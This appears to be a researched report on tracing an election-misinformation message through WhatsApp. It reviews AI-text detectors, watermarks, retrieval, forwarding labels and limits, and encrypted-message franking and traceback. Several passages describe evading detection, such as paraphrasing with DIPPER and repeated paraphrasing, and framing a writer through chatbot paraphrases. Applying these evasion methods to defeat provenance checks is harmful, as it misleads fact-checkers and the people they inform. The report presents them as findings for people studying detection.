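Other detectors are likelihood-based tests, which need no labelled examples. The software runs the text through a language model and records how probable the model considered each token. Chatbots tend to pick likely tokens, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. A common measure is perplexity:

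perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵢ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, given the tokens before it. Low perplexity suggests AI writing. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between ten equally likely tokens.

But predictability also depends on the subject and on what the user asked for. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had small models summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences and compared the results with the BBC's own summaries. When the test used the original prompt, the perplexity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, separated the two groups with an AUC of 99%. Without the prompt, which almost never accompanies a forwarded message, the AUC was 48%, no better than guessing.

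More elaborate tests try to correct for this. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and checks how much less probable it becomes, since a chatbot's own wording tends to be more probable than close alternatives. Binoculars compares scores from two closely related models, so an unusual subject affects both scores.

### Short messages

Likelihood-based tests do badly on short texts. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tried three of them on human-written encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, and on AI versions generated by two small open-weight models. They set a separate threshold for each text length so that each test would flag about 5% of human texts. The table shows the share of AI texts that two of the tests detected.

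| Tokens | Binoculars | Log-likelihood (average predictability) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

On texts of 10 tokens, the log-likelihood test flagged a smaller share of AI texts than of human ones. Even at 200 tokens, longer than Bilal's version of the notice, Binoculars missed two in five AI texts.

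A detector that uses one threshold for every length has another problem. A score averaged over a few tokens varies more than one averaged over many, so short human texts cross the threshold more often by chance. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the false positive rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where n₀ is the length at which the developers set the threshold, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false positive rate. A threshold set at 200 tokens should then flag 36% of human texts of 10 tokens. For Binoculars, the measured rate was 29.4%, and it was still 16.7% at 50 tokens.

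The log-likelihood test made the opposite error, mistaking AI texts for human ones. Its model has little context for predicting a short text, so the text looks less predictable and therefore more human. With a threshold set for 200-token texts, the test flagged only 1% of 10-token human texts as AI-written, but it missed more AI texts.

Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector report "not enough text" when it can't catch a reasonable share of AI texts at a given length. When they required evidence that a detector could catch half, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. They estimate that the log-likelihood test would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%.

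Trained classifiers work better on short texts because their developers tune them to separate human from AI writing. *SPADE* (2026) describes one with an AUC of 98.2% on creative writing cut to 75 tokens, compared with 78.7% for Binoculars. Results for older classifiers are weaker. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), a classifier based on the model RoBERTa lost the least accuracy of the detectors tested when researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50, but it still performed poorly on the shortest texts.

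A comparison in the industry track of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, found that automatic detectors did better than watermarks on short texts. This is plausible because a watermark adds only a little evidence per token, while a detector can use punctuation, vocabulary and sentence structure. A company can combine the two methods, and *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) reports that hybrid tests beat either method alone under a wide range of conditions. A detector's false positive rate, unlike a watermark's, has to be estimated from samples of human writing, which may not resemble the message in question.

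### Informal and non-English messages

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary chat. The researchers collected real messages from Telegram and Reddit in 17 languages, then had two AI models imitate the people who wrote them. The models received a description of each user and, in half the cases, examples of the user's past conversations. The imitations averaged only 136 characters.

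The best classifier trained on these messages had an AUC of 97%. Even on messages of up to 50 characters, its AUC was 92%, compared with 62% for Binoculars. But when Trokhymovych and colleagues tried the classifier on posts by real AI-powered Twitter accounts, its AUC fell to 71%. Those accounts should have been fairly easy to detect, since they used older models and researchers had found them through posts that revealed they were AI-powered.

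Detection also depends on which chatbot wrote the message. A classifier trained on a different collection of social media posts had an AUC of 81% on imitations by the smaller of the two models and 60% on those by the larger one. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable than either.

The new classifier had an AUC above 93% in 16 of the 17 languages tested, including Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, but 73% in Chinese. The tests didn't include Hindi or any other Indian language.

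*DetectRL-X* (2026) also found that a trained classifier detected AI-written text better than statistical tests did. On short texts in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, likelihood-based and other statistical tests scored 45–55% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, compared with 55–65% in other languages. The classifier scored at least 96%.

Detectors built for English can fail completely in another language. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five popular free detectors on AI-written Kazakh passages and on Kazakh passages that people had published before ChatGPT existed. TMR flagged 81.4% of the human passages but only about half of the AI-written ones. Fakespot flagged 87.6% of 50-word human excerpts. A third detector flagged none of the passages, human or AI-written.

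Training on Kazakh helped, but short texts still caused false alarms. A classifier that ranked full-length AI passages above human ones almost perfectly flagged 24.4% of 50-word human excerpts as AI at its default threshold. Ozaman traces this partly to the training data, in which the AI texts were shorter than the human ones, so the classifier learned to treat short length as a sign of AI. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 1%, but the classifier then caught only 47% of passages by KazLLM, a Kazakh-built model it had not seen in training.

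When Ozaman converted AI-written Kazakh from Cyrillic to Latin letters, none of the detectors could recognise it unless the software dealt with the change of script first. AI-written Hindi in Latin letters may be similarly hard to recognise in Indian chats.

*When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of short social media posts, advises investigators to combine the text with other evidence, such as how often an account posts and whether groups of accounts act together. Dev can see only the message and the account that sent it to him. As with a watermark, a detector might flag his Hindi text because of Chitra's translation software and not Anita's chatbot.

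### Why most flags can be wrong

When AI-written messages are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the false positive rate is 1% instead of the 5% assumed earlier. If chatbots wrote 100 of 10,000 messages, a test with a true positive rate of 90% would flag 90 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 human-written messages. Only 48% of its 189 flags would be correct.

The odds that a flagged message is AI-written equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. This test multiplies the odds by 90, raising them from 1:99 to 90:99. On 50-token texts, Binoculars multiplies them by only about 4.

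The next table shows the share of flags that would be correct if AI wrote 0.1%, 1% or 10% of messages. The Binoculars rows use Janga and Zhan's results and a 5% false positive rate.

| Test | AI wrote 0.1% | AI wrote 1% | AI wrote 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% true positives, 1% false positives | 8% | 48% | 91% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens | 1% | 11% | 57% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens | 0.4% | 4% | 32% |

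The reliability of a flag therefore depends on how common AI-written text is among the messages being checked. Suspicious-looking messages sent to a tipline may include more AI-written text than ordinary chats, which would make a flag there more believable. A company that scanned every message on users' phones would be looking for something much rarer. Poor detectors can mislead even where AI text is fairly common. Ozaman calculates that if AI wrote 5% of the Kazakh texts submitted to a school, 93% of Fakespot's flags and 97% of TMR's would be on honest writers' work.

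If AI wrote 1% of messages, a test that catches 90% of them would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right. Measuring such a low rate is difficult because 10,000 human messages would produce only about ten false alarms. The developers would also need a suitable sample for each kind of writing. In Janga and Zhan's experiment, the same log-likelihood threshold at 50 tokens flagged 13.2% of human texts from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news articles.

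### Is there a limit to how good detectors can get?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can have an AUC higher than

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing. For any set of possible texts, there is some chance that a person's text falls in it and some chance that a chatbot's does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all sets. It is 0 if people and chatbots produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same texts.

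The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The formula gives the area under the ROC curve when the true positive rate is as high as this limit allows at every false positive rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 100% |

By the same rule, the test in the base-rate example, which has a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate, is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

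The formula implies that detection is hopeless only if TV shrinks as chatbots get better at imitating people. As evidence that it does, Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that larger versions of GPT-2 wrote text closer to ordinary web pages than smaller versions did. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and they acknowledge that the true TV between human and AI writing is extremely hard to estimate. A watermark can avoid this limit by deliberately making a chatbot's writing different from a person's.

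Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but argue that it is too pessimistic when investigators have more than one sample. Even a small difference between human and AI writing can be detected with enough independent texts from the same source. They proved that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples the number needed. Longer texts help for the same reason. Their main example is a Twitter account with many posts, all written either by a person or by a bot.

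Suppose that 55% of a chatbot's messages contain a certain phrase, compared with 45% of people's, and that the messages don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is then 0.1. A detector that looks for the phrase in one message has an AUC of 55%. If it counts how many of 100 independent messages from the same source contain the phrase, its AUC is about 92%.

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested classifiers on Twitter accounts. One had an AUC of 72% on single posts. When they averaged its scores over 20 posts from each account, the AUC rose to about 97%.

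A single short forward doesn't give investigators this advantage. A thousand copies of Dev's message are still one sample, because they all contain the same words. Collecting other messages from the account that sent it to him wouldn't help much either. That person only forwarded the notice, so their own writing isn't evidence of who composed it. The method suits an account that regularly posts its own AI-written messages, such as a scammer's or a bot's.

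The theoretical limit may not be the main obstacle yet. Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 92% on messages of up to 50 characters, which would be impossible if TV were below 0.6. Even very short messages from those two AI models therefore differed a good deal from human ones. The classifier did much worse on the Twitter posts, but these came from unfamiliar writers and models, and it may have missed differences that a better detector would find. For now, Dev's fact-checker has to rely on existing detectors, which are severely limited on a single message from an unknown chatbot.

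### Searching an AI company's records

Retrieval avoids the limit because it checks a message against copies of the text an AI company has generated, so it doesn't depend on how human the message sounds. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed the method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), after showing that paraphrasing could easily defeat other detectors.

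The paraphrases came from DIPPER, a purpose-built language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its training data was 6.3 million pairs of passages from foreign novels with more than one English translation, because two translators word the same paragraph differently. Users can control how much DIPPER changes the vocabulary and reorders the text.

The table shows how paraphrasing with DIPPER affected the detection of 300-token texts written by GPT-2 XL. DIPPER was set to make large changes to both the wording and the order of the content. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

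| Detector | Caught before paraphrase | Caught after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero (a commercial detector) | 13.9% | 1.2% |

OpenAI's classifier was weak even before the paraphrase, and the company withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Krishna and colleagues' defence has four steps:

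1. The AI company stores every answer its model writes.
2. Someone submits a suspicious text.
3. The software finds the stored answer most similar to it.
4. If the similarity is above a threshold, the software reports that the company's model probably wrote the text.

The researchers tried comparing texts by meaning, using embeddings, and by shared words, using BM25, a standard search-engine formula that gives rare words more weight. BM25 worked better. On long answers to questions, with 3,000 stored answers from GPT-2 XL, it found 97.8% of heavily paraphrased texts, compared with 87.7% for embeddings. Both found every unchanged text.

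In a larger test, Krishna and colleagues stored 15 million texts based on books and another 15 million based on Wikipedia. At a 1% false positive rate, BM25 found 97.3% of the paraphrased book texts and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. With only 1 million stored texts, it found 98.3% of the book texts and 90.0% of the Wikipedia ones.

Fifteen million is a small number for a popular chatbot. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT received about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. Storing the answers would have taken only about 5 terabytes a month, roughly one portable hard disk. Keeping the search accurate may be harder. The drop on Wikipedia texts suggests a bigger database contains more near-matches, and before an election many users might ask for similar polling notices.

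Message length matters for retrieval too, though less than for the other methods. With 2 million stored texts, BM25 found fewer than 25% of paraphrases that were 20 tokens long. The rate rose steeply with length and began to level off at around 50 tokens. Bilal's 120-token version would therefore be long enough to search for.

Repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval as well. Sadasivan and colleagues ran texts through the paraphrasing model DIPPER five times in a row, and the share that retrieval detected fell from nearly 100% to below 60%.

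### What company records can't show

A match with a stored answer doesn't prove that the chatbot composed the message. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone can frame a human writer by asking a chatbot to paraphrase the writer's text. The company stores the paraphrase, and a search then matches the original to it. This worked every time they tried it. As with a watermark, a false match could also happen by accident when someone asks a chatbot to reword a person's text. But if a copy was circulating before the company stored the matching answer, the chatbot can't have composed that copy.

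Chatbots also sometimes repeat famous texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well, to avoid crediting the chatbot with somebody else's words.

A failed search doesn't show that a person wrote the message, because each company can search only its own records, and text generated in a private mode or by a model running on a laptop may not be recorded.

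Anita might also delete her conversation after posting the notice, so the record may be gone before anyone sends the notice to a tipline. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their data erased. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI-generated text is a good enough reason to override deletion requests temporarily. They cite the law's exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims, but this is their own interpretation. Overriding requests would also mean keeping millions of people's private conversations in case one later became relevant.

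Krishna and colleagues recommend limiting access to trusted users, restricting the number of searches and answering only yes or no, to reduce the risk Aaronson raised that searches might reveal how other people use the chatbot. Under these limits, a fact-checker wouldn't learn which account asked for the notice, but the company could look it up in the matching record.

BM25 matches shared words, so it would probably miss Chitra's Hindi version. The fact-checker could translate it back into English before searching, or the company could use embeddings that cover both languages. Krishna and colleagues tested only English texts, so their detection rates don't apply to either approach. If Chitra translated the notice with a second company's chatbot, searching that company's records for the Hindi text should work much better, since nobody changed it afterward.

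A company may also be able to recognise its model's writing without storing conversations. Ardoin and colleagues ran the BBC summaries through the model that might have written them and measured its activations, the numbers it calculates internally for each token. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated Llama-3.1-8B's summaries from the BBC's with an AUC of 99%, even without the prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals, which anyone can have for an open-weight model, so it might work on text generated on a laptop that kept no log. The evidence so far only compares unedited summaries with human ones, so it doesn't show whether the method can distinguish a model's writing from another chatbot's, or recognise it after someone like Bilal or Chitra has changed it.

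## What do forwarding labels tell recipients?

A forwarding label shows recipients that the sender forwarded a message instead of typing it, and whether the message has come through a long chain of chats. If the watermark tests and detectors find nothing in Dev's Hindi message, he still has the label. It is evidence only of the message's path since someone last typed or pasted the words.

### How phones keep count

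WhatsApp's server can't read messages, so phones count how many times a message has been forwarded. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows the app's test versions, a message contains a hidden counter that goes up by one with each forward. The counter doesn't record who created the message or who sent it previously.

The recipient's app turns the forwarding count into a label. "Forwarded" appears the first time someone uses the forward option, as the Indian fact-checking site BOOM explained when WhatsApp launched the label in 2018. After a chain of five chats, the label changes to "Forwarded many times". WhatsApp used to show the exact count in a message's details but removed that feature, so a recipient can't tell six forwards from sixty. WhatsApp told BOOM that it doesn't display the original creator because doing so could harm people who share private information.

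Pasting resets the count because it belongs to the message and not to its words. In the polling-hours example, recipients would see these labels:

| What happened | Label |
|---|---|
| Anita pasted the chatbot's notice | None |
| Bilal pasted a shorter version | None |
| Chitra pasted a Hindi translation | None |
| People forwarded the Hindi message for the first to fourth time | "Forwarded" |
| People forwarded it a fifth and sixth time, and it reached Dev | "Forwarded many times" |

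Three groups saw the notice with no label, so a missing label doesn't show that the sender wrote the message. The server also can't check the count, so a modified app could in principle send a forwarded message with the count set to zero.

### A long chain is not the same as a large audience

The forwarding count measures the length of one chain, not how many people have seen the message. If Chitra forwarded a message to 500 chats in batches of five, every copy would be one step from her and labelled only "Forwarded". If five people in turn each forwarded a message to one other person in a private chat, it would be labelled "Forwarded many times" after reaching only a handful of people. If everyone who received a message forwarded it to five others, the fifth round alone would produce 3,125 copies with that same label.

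Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, note that a message labelled "Forwarded many times" might have been forwarded five times or a million. They studied 53,389 messages from 164 groups, which 31 residents of an Indian village had agreed to share. Only 604, about 1%, had the label, and the researchers classified just over a quarter of these as misinformation.

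A recipient in this village who treated the label as a sign of falsehood would therefore have been wrong most of the time. The label may still be a useful warning if other messages are false less often, but the researchers didn't classify the other 52,785, so the study can't show that. The participants were also all men, mostly in their twenties, and none was Muslim, though Muslims make up about 30% of the village.

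Some other apps reveal more. Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues (2022) write in *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?* that Telegram shows the original source of a forwarded message. China's WeChat shows the original senders' names when a user forwards several messages together, but not when the user forwards only one. On Telegram, Dev might have seen Chitra's name at once, though not Bilal's or Anita's.

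WhatsApp is extending its own labeling to Status, the feature for updates that disappear after a day. In May 2026 it was testing a "Reshared many times" label, according to LatestLY's *WhatsApp ‘Reshared Many Times’ Label Introduced to Tackle Misinformation in Status Updates*. The label appears after five shares, and again the app keeps no history of who shared the update.

### Do people trust a labelled message less?

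In the one experiment that tested this directly, people trusted labelled messages only slightly less. Tandoc and colleagues, whose study WhatsApp funded, showed 266 WhatsApp users in Singapore screenshots of two messages in random order, one with the "Forwarded" label and one without. Each participant saw two messages on the same side, either for or against homosexuality, a divisive subject in Singapore. Participants rated each message's credibility from 1 to 7 on six items, such as whether it was accurate, fair and believable.

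The average rating was 3.27 with the label and 3.47 without it. The 0.2-point difference is a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers report a partial eta squared of .036, meaning the label explained 3.6% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

The paper's printed statistics don't quite match. It reports an F value of 4.35 and a p-value of .002, but that F value would give a p-value of about .04 and an effect size of about .016. The reported p-value and effect size both fit an F value of about 9.7, so 4.35 may be a misprint. The difference is statistically significant either way, but if 4.35 is correct, the effect would be less than half the size reported.

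Participants' own opinions could matter more than the label. Participants with positive attitudes toward homosexuality rated messages they agreed with 0.54 points higher than messages they disagreed with. The gap was 0.13 points for participants with negative attitudes.

The experiment probably overstates how much the label matters in everyday use. People in a survey look closely at a screenshot, but a few of the people interviewed later had never noticed the label until the researchers mentioned it. Because the messages expressed opinions, the results also don't show whether the label helps people tell true claims from false ones.

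A trusted name in the text may have more influence. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, attributed to BBC News or to no source. The BBC's name made messages more credible, and people responded to false messages with the BBC's name much as they did to true ones. Vaccari and colleagues also describe an experiment in Colombia and Mexico in which a link to a news outlet made false WhatsApp stories more believable. Neither experiment tested forwarding labels, so it isn't clear whether a label would offset the effect of a trusted name on a false message. That question matters for Anita's notice, which looks as if it came from an election office.

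Nobody seems to have repeated the Singapore experiment in India or Brazil, where researchers have documented a great deal of political misinformation on WhatsApp.

### What people think the labels mean

To explain their result, Tandoc and colleagues interviewed 18 people and held five focus groups with another 46. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 65.) Participants interpreted the label in several ways, some of them contradictory.

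Many people understood the forwarding label the way WhatsApp intended, as a sign that the sender hadn't written the message. Others thought it meant that nobody had altered the message, which made the message seem more trustworthy. One student was reassured by the label on an instruction from his professor because it meant the research assistant who forwarded it couldn't have added extra work. That reasoning is sound when the source is known, but it doesn't help if the original message was false.

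One focus-group member thought the double arrow made a message more reliable because more people had forwarded it. An older interviewee liked receiving forwards because they showed that someone had thought of her.

According to the abstract, users associate the label with "originality and sincerity", but participants described insincerity in the interviews. Some felt that a person who forwards a greeting hasn't made an effort. They gave labelled messages less attention, and one said it was less awkward to correct a friend who had only forwarded a false claim. If forwarding seems lazy, people may copy and paste instead to appear more sincere. Tandoc and colleagues warn that this could help false messages spread without a label. Copying would also remove the only visible trace of the message's path.

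In *Beyond Quick Fixes* (2023), which draws on 102 interviews, researchers at Loughborough University in the UK found similar confusion. Garimella and colleagues say it found that people interpret the labels in varied ways, which makes the labels less effective against misinformation. The Loughborough researchers recommended that WhatsApp make the connection with misinformation more explicit.

The Everyday Misinformation Project's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in the UK. Only about 10% of messaging users understood the labels as intended, as a warning. About half didn't remember seeing them, didn't know what they meant or were unsure. The most common misinterpretation was that the labels marked viral entertainment, such as jokes and videos. Around 10% took them as a recommendation, thinking they indicated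 accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant content.

Younger people and those who strongly trust what they see in messaging apps were more likely to misinterpret forwarding labels. Older people and those with less formal education were less likely to know the labels at all. Frequent users were less likely to think the labels meant the content was accurate, but still tended to associate them with jokes and popular posts.

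The 10% figure is easy to misread because respondents were answering a question about what the labels indicate that a message "potentially contains". Someone who answered "jokes" may still know that the sender didn't write the message. That answer is reasonable enough, since WhatsApp says that people forward funny videos, memes and prayers. The survey is good evidence that the labels fail as misinformation warnings, but weaker evidence about whether people understand the word "Forwarded".

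### The forwarding limits

WhatsApp also limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, which works even if nobody reads the labels. Before July 2018, a user could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, and recipients saw no label, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp began tightening the rules after mob killings in India linked to rumours on the app. It tested a limit of five chats in India and 20 elsewhere, then made five the limit worldwide in January 2019, according to a later update to its announcement (WhatsApp, 2018).

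The current forwarding limits depend on the message's history. The figures come from Guiding Tech's *Why Can’t I Forward Messages on WhatsApp* and, for the strictest limit, from WhatsApp.

| Message | Most chats at one time |
|---|---|
| Not forwarded before | 5 |
| "Forwarded" | 5, including no more than one group |
| "Forwarded many times" | 1 |

Facebook Messenger had already limited forwarding to five chats when WhatsApp announced its one-chat rule in 2020, according to PhoneArena's *WhatsApp limits message forwarding to "one chat at a time"*.

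These limits apply to each forward, not to the total, so a determined sender can repeat the process. Pasted text isn't subject to them. A single chat can also be a large group, and the biggest in the village study had 661 members.

### Did the limits slow anything down?

A calculation shows why a forwarding limit might stop one message but only delay another. Suppose every group has 33 members, the average in the village study, and groups share no members except the person who forwards the message from one to the other. If 2% of the 32 people who receive a message in each group forward it to five new groups each, every group leads to an average of 3.2 more, and the message spreads quickly. With a limit of one group, the average falls to 0.64 and the message dies out. If 5% of recipients forward it, every group still leads to an average of 1.6 more under the one-group limit, so the message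 keeps spreading, though more slowly than with a limit of five.

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, ran a more realistic simulation using data from public political groups around elections. The data covered 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. The researchers treated two groups as connected if they had a member in common, then simulated the spread of a message much as epidemiologists simulate a disease:

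1. One randomly chosen user shares the message in a limited number of groups.
2. Everyone in those groups is now "exposed" to it.
3. Each exposed user has a fixed chance of becoming "infected", which means sharing the message in turn.
4. The process repeats until the message stops spreading or has infected everyone.

One paper compared forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. Lower limits slowed the spread about tenfold, or up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256, according to the paper's conclusion. But a highly viral message still reached the whole network.

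Melo and colleagues converted the simulation's steps into minutes by measuring the gaps between postings of the same image in the real groups. In one version of the simulation, with a limit of five and a 10% chance of sharing, the message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes. It took about two days to reach half the users in Brazil and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. The Indian figure partly reflects automated, spam-like posting in the groups they studied.

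Within the simulation, the limit caused the delay, because the researchers changed it while keeping the network and the chance of sharing the same. Real users might get around the limit by forwarding several times or copying and pasting, which the simulation leaves out. Its timings come from images in public groups, so text in private chats may spread differently. The study also predates the one-chat limit.

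The evidence on that limit comes from WhatsApp, which introduced it in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Later that month, the company said that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The server can't read the forward count, so the figure presumably comes from statistics that the app reports.

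A fall that large so soon after the change suggests the limit had an effect. Some of the fall would have been automatic. If people had been sending each of these messages to an average of 3.3 chats, a limit of one would cut the total by 70% even with just as many people tapping "forward".

But this was a before-and-after comparison, with no group of users left on the old rules. WhatsApp had said that forwarding rose significantly in the weeks before the change, so some of the fall might have happened anyway as the first shock of the pandemic passed. The figure also leaves out pasted copies, a loophole that the technology site Gadgets 360 pointed out at the time. If some people switched from forwarding to pasting, the spread of the content fell by less than 70%. The figure doesn't show how much of the missing traffic was false either, since the limit applies regardless of what a message says.

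WhatsApp says that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after its earlier limits, but the worldwide total can't separate the limits' effect from other trends. For a time, the limit was five in India and 20 in other countries, so comparing changes in India with changes elsewhere could have helped to do that.

### Searching for a forwarded message on the web

WhatsApp has also added a search button to text messages that people have forwarded many times. WABetaInfo says that recipients on Android and iPhone can tap it to look the message up on the web. This sends the text to a search engine, outside the encrypted chat, but only if the recipient chooses to search.

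The button could help with old rumours. Fact-checkers had already debunked much of the misinformation that circulated in the Indian village, but none of the 604 viral messages contained a fact-check. A recipient who searched might have found one. The button is less useful for a new local claim like Anita's, because there may be nothing online about it yet. Dev could do better by checking the election office's website for the closing time.

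A search may also find an earlier copy of the text, which would help a fact-checker reconstruct its path. But the button appears only after a long chain of forwards, so members of the first three groups to receive the notice wouldn't have had it.

### Forwarding labels and AI labels

WhatsApp may soon label AI content too. In September 2026 it was testing such a label in a beta version of the app, according to The News International's *WhatsApp tests AI content labels, unofficial app warnings* (2026). The label would give recipients information about a message's origin, which a forwarding label doesn't.

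Knowing that AI wrote a message may not make people much more sceptical of it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about four policy proposals. Some saw a label saying that AI had written the message, some saw a label naming a person as the author, and others saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's minds, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether people intended to share them.

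Other studies have found some effect on belief. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels on images made people less likely to believe the false claims the images illustrated. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with AI-generated images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Text pasted into a chat may have lost any sign that a chatbot wrote it, so a missing AI label could mislead people there in the same way.

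No published experiment seems to have put a forwarding label and an AI label on the same message. Readers could easily confuse the two by taking "Forwarded many times" as a sign of a bot or an organised campaign. But the forwarding count rises the same way whoever wrote the text. If Chitra had made up the notice and typed it in Hindi herself, without AI, Dev would have seen the same label.

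## Can the first sender be found without breaking encryption?

A messaging service could find the first sender of a forwarded message without reading everyone's chats, but it would have to build tracing into the app, and a recipient would have to report the message. Cryptographers have designed several such systems, which keep unreported messages unreadable but make senders less anonymous. They can trace a message only to the start of one chain of forwards. For Dev's message, that is Chitra, who translated the notice but didn't invent it.

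### What reports and metadata reveal

If Dev reports the Hindi message, WhatsApp gets the text and learns which account sent it to him. That account belongs to the sixth forwarder, who may know no more about the notice than Dev does.

The company could also study its metadata, such as who messages whom and how often. An account that contacts hundreds of strangers in an hour looks suspicious regardless of what it sends. Kamara and colleagues concluded that user reports and metadata analysis are the detection methods most likely to preserve the privacy and security of encrypted chats.

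Metadata is much less useful for following a chain. The sixth forwarder might have received 200 messages that morning, and the server's records wouldn't show which of them was forwarded to Dev. A company could solve this by recording every sender and recipient and marking every forward, but Peale and colleagues object that this would take a great deal of storage and could compromise privacy. Anyone who obtained the log, legally or not, could see who talks to whom.

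### Message franking: proving what a message said

A report is only useful if the company can trust it. Since encrypted chats are deniable, Dev could invent a message and claim that a neighbour had sent it. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for Messenger, prevents this. Rahalkar and Virgaonkar, in *SoK: Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, describe six steps:

1. The sender's phone creates a random key and uses it to calculate a short code from the message.
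2. The phone encrypts the message and the key together, then sends the result to Facebook with the code.
3. Facebook signs the code, which ties it to the sender's account, and passes everything on.
4. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and checks that the key and the message produce the same code.
5. If the recipient reports the message, the phone sends Facebook the message, the key, the code and the signature.
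6. Facebook checks its signature and recalculates the code.

Facebook can't read the message from the code, but neither the sender nor the recipient can later pass off different words as the original. Facebook learns the message and its immediate sender only after a report. Each message requires a little extra data and computing.

The first version had a flaw in its handling of attachments. A sender could craft one encrypted file that opened as an abusive picture with one key and a harmless picture with another. By sending the file twice, once with each key, the sender could make Facebook see only the harmless picture when the recipient reported the abusive one. Researchers have since designed versions that prevent this.

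Franking can't stop a recipient from reporting a genuine message out of context. Suppose a neighbour asks Bilal, "What does that fake notice say?" and he pastes it in reply. If the neighbour reports only the reply, Bilal seems to be spreading the notice.

*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) proposes that the server keep two counters for each person in a chat, one for messages sent and one for messages received. Each time a message is sent or received, the server attaches the current counts to a signed receipt, without reading the message. A moderator can then put the reported messages in order and see how many are missing. If a report includes the 12th and 15th messages Bilal sent but none between them, the moderator knows that two were left out.

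Transcript franking lets a user report any part of a conversation, including their own messages, which ordinary franking doesn't allow. The server has to store only four numbers for a two-person chat, or 66 for a group of 33. The server gets no information about other chats, so transcript franking would help a moderator judge Bilal's behaviour but wouldn't lead back to Anita.

### Traceback: following the chain

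Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019), in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, extended reporting to earlier senders. Suppose A writes a message, m, and sends it to B, who forwards it to C. Each time someone sends the message, the two phones share a new tracing key, and the sender's phone gives the server two pieces of scrambled data to store:

| Step | ID | Encrypted pointer |
|---|---|---|
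| A sends to B | F(k₁, m) | Enc(k₁, k₀) |
| B forwards to C | F(k₂, m) | Enc(k₂, k₁) |

F turns a key and a message into an ID that looks random. Enc(k₂, k₁) is the key k₁ encrypted with k₂. A's message is new, so there is no earlier key, and A's phone uses a random one, k₀, instead.

If C reports the message, C's phone gives the server m and k₂. The server then works backwards:

1. It calculates F(k₂, m) and finds B's row.
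2. It uses k₂ to decrypt the pointer in that row, which gives it k₁.
3. It calculates F(k₁, m) and finds A's row.
4. It decrypts that pointer and gets k₀. No row matches F(k₀, m), so A started the chain.

Before the report, the server stores the rows but only the users have the keys to them. A report unlocks only the rows in the reported message's chain. C can't frame an innocent person, because a false report would have to match an ID already in the table. B could use a modified app to break the link to A, but the trace would then end at B, who would appear to be the source.

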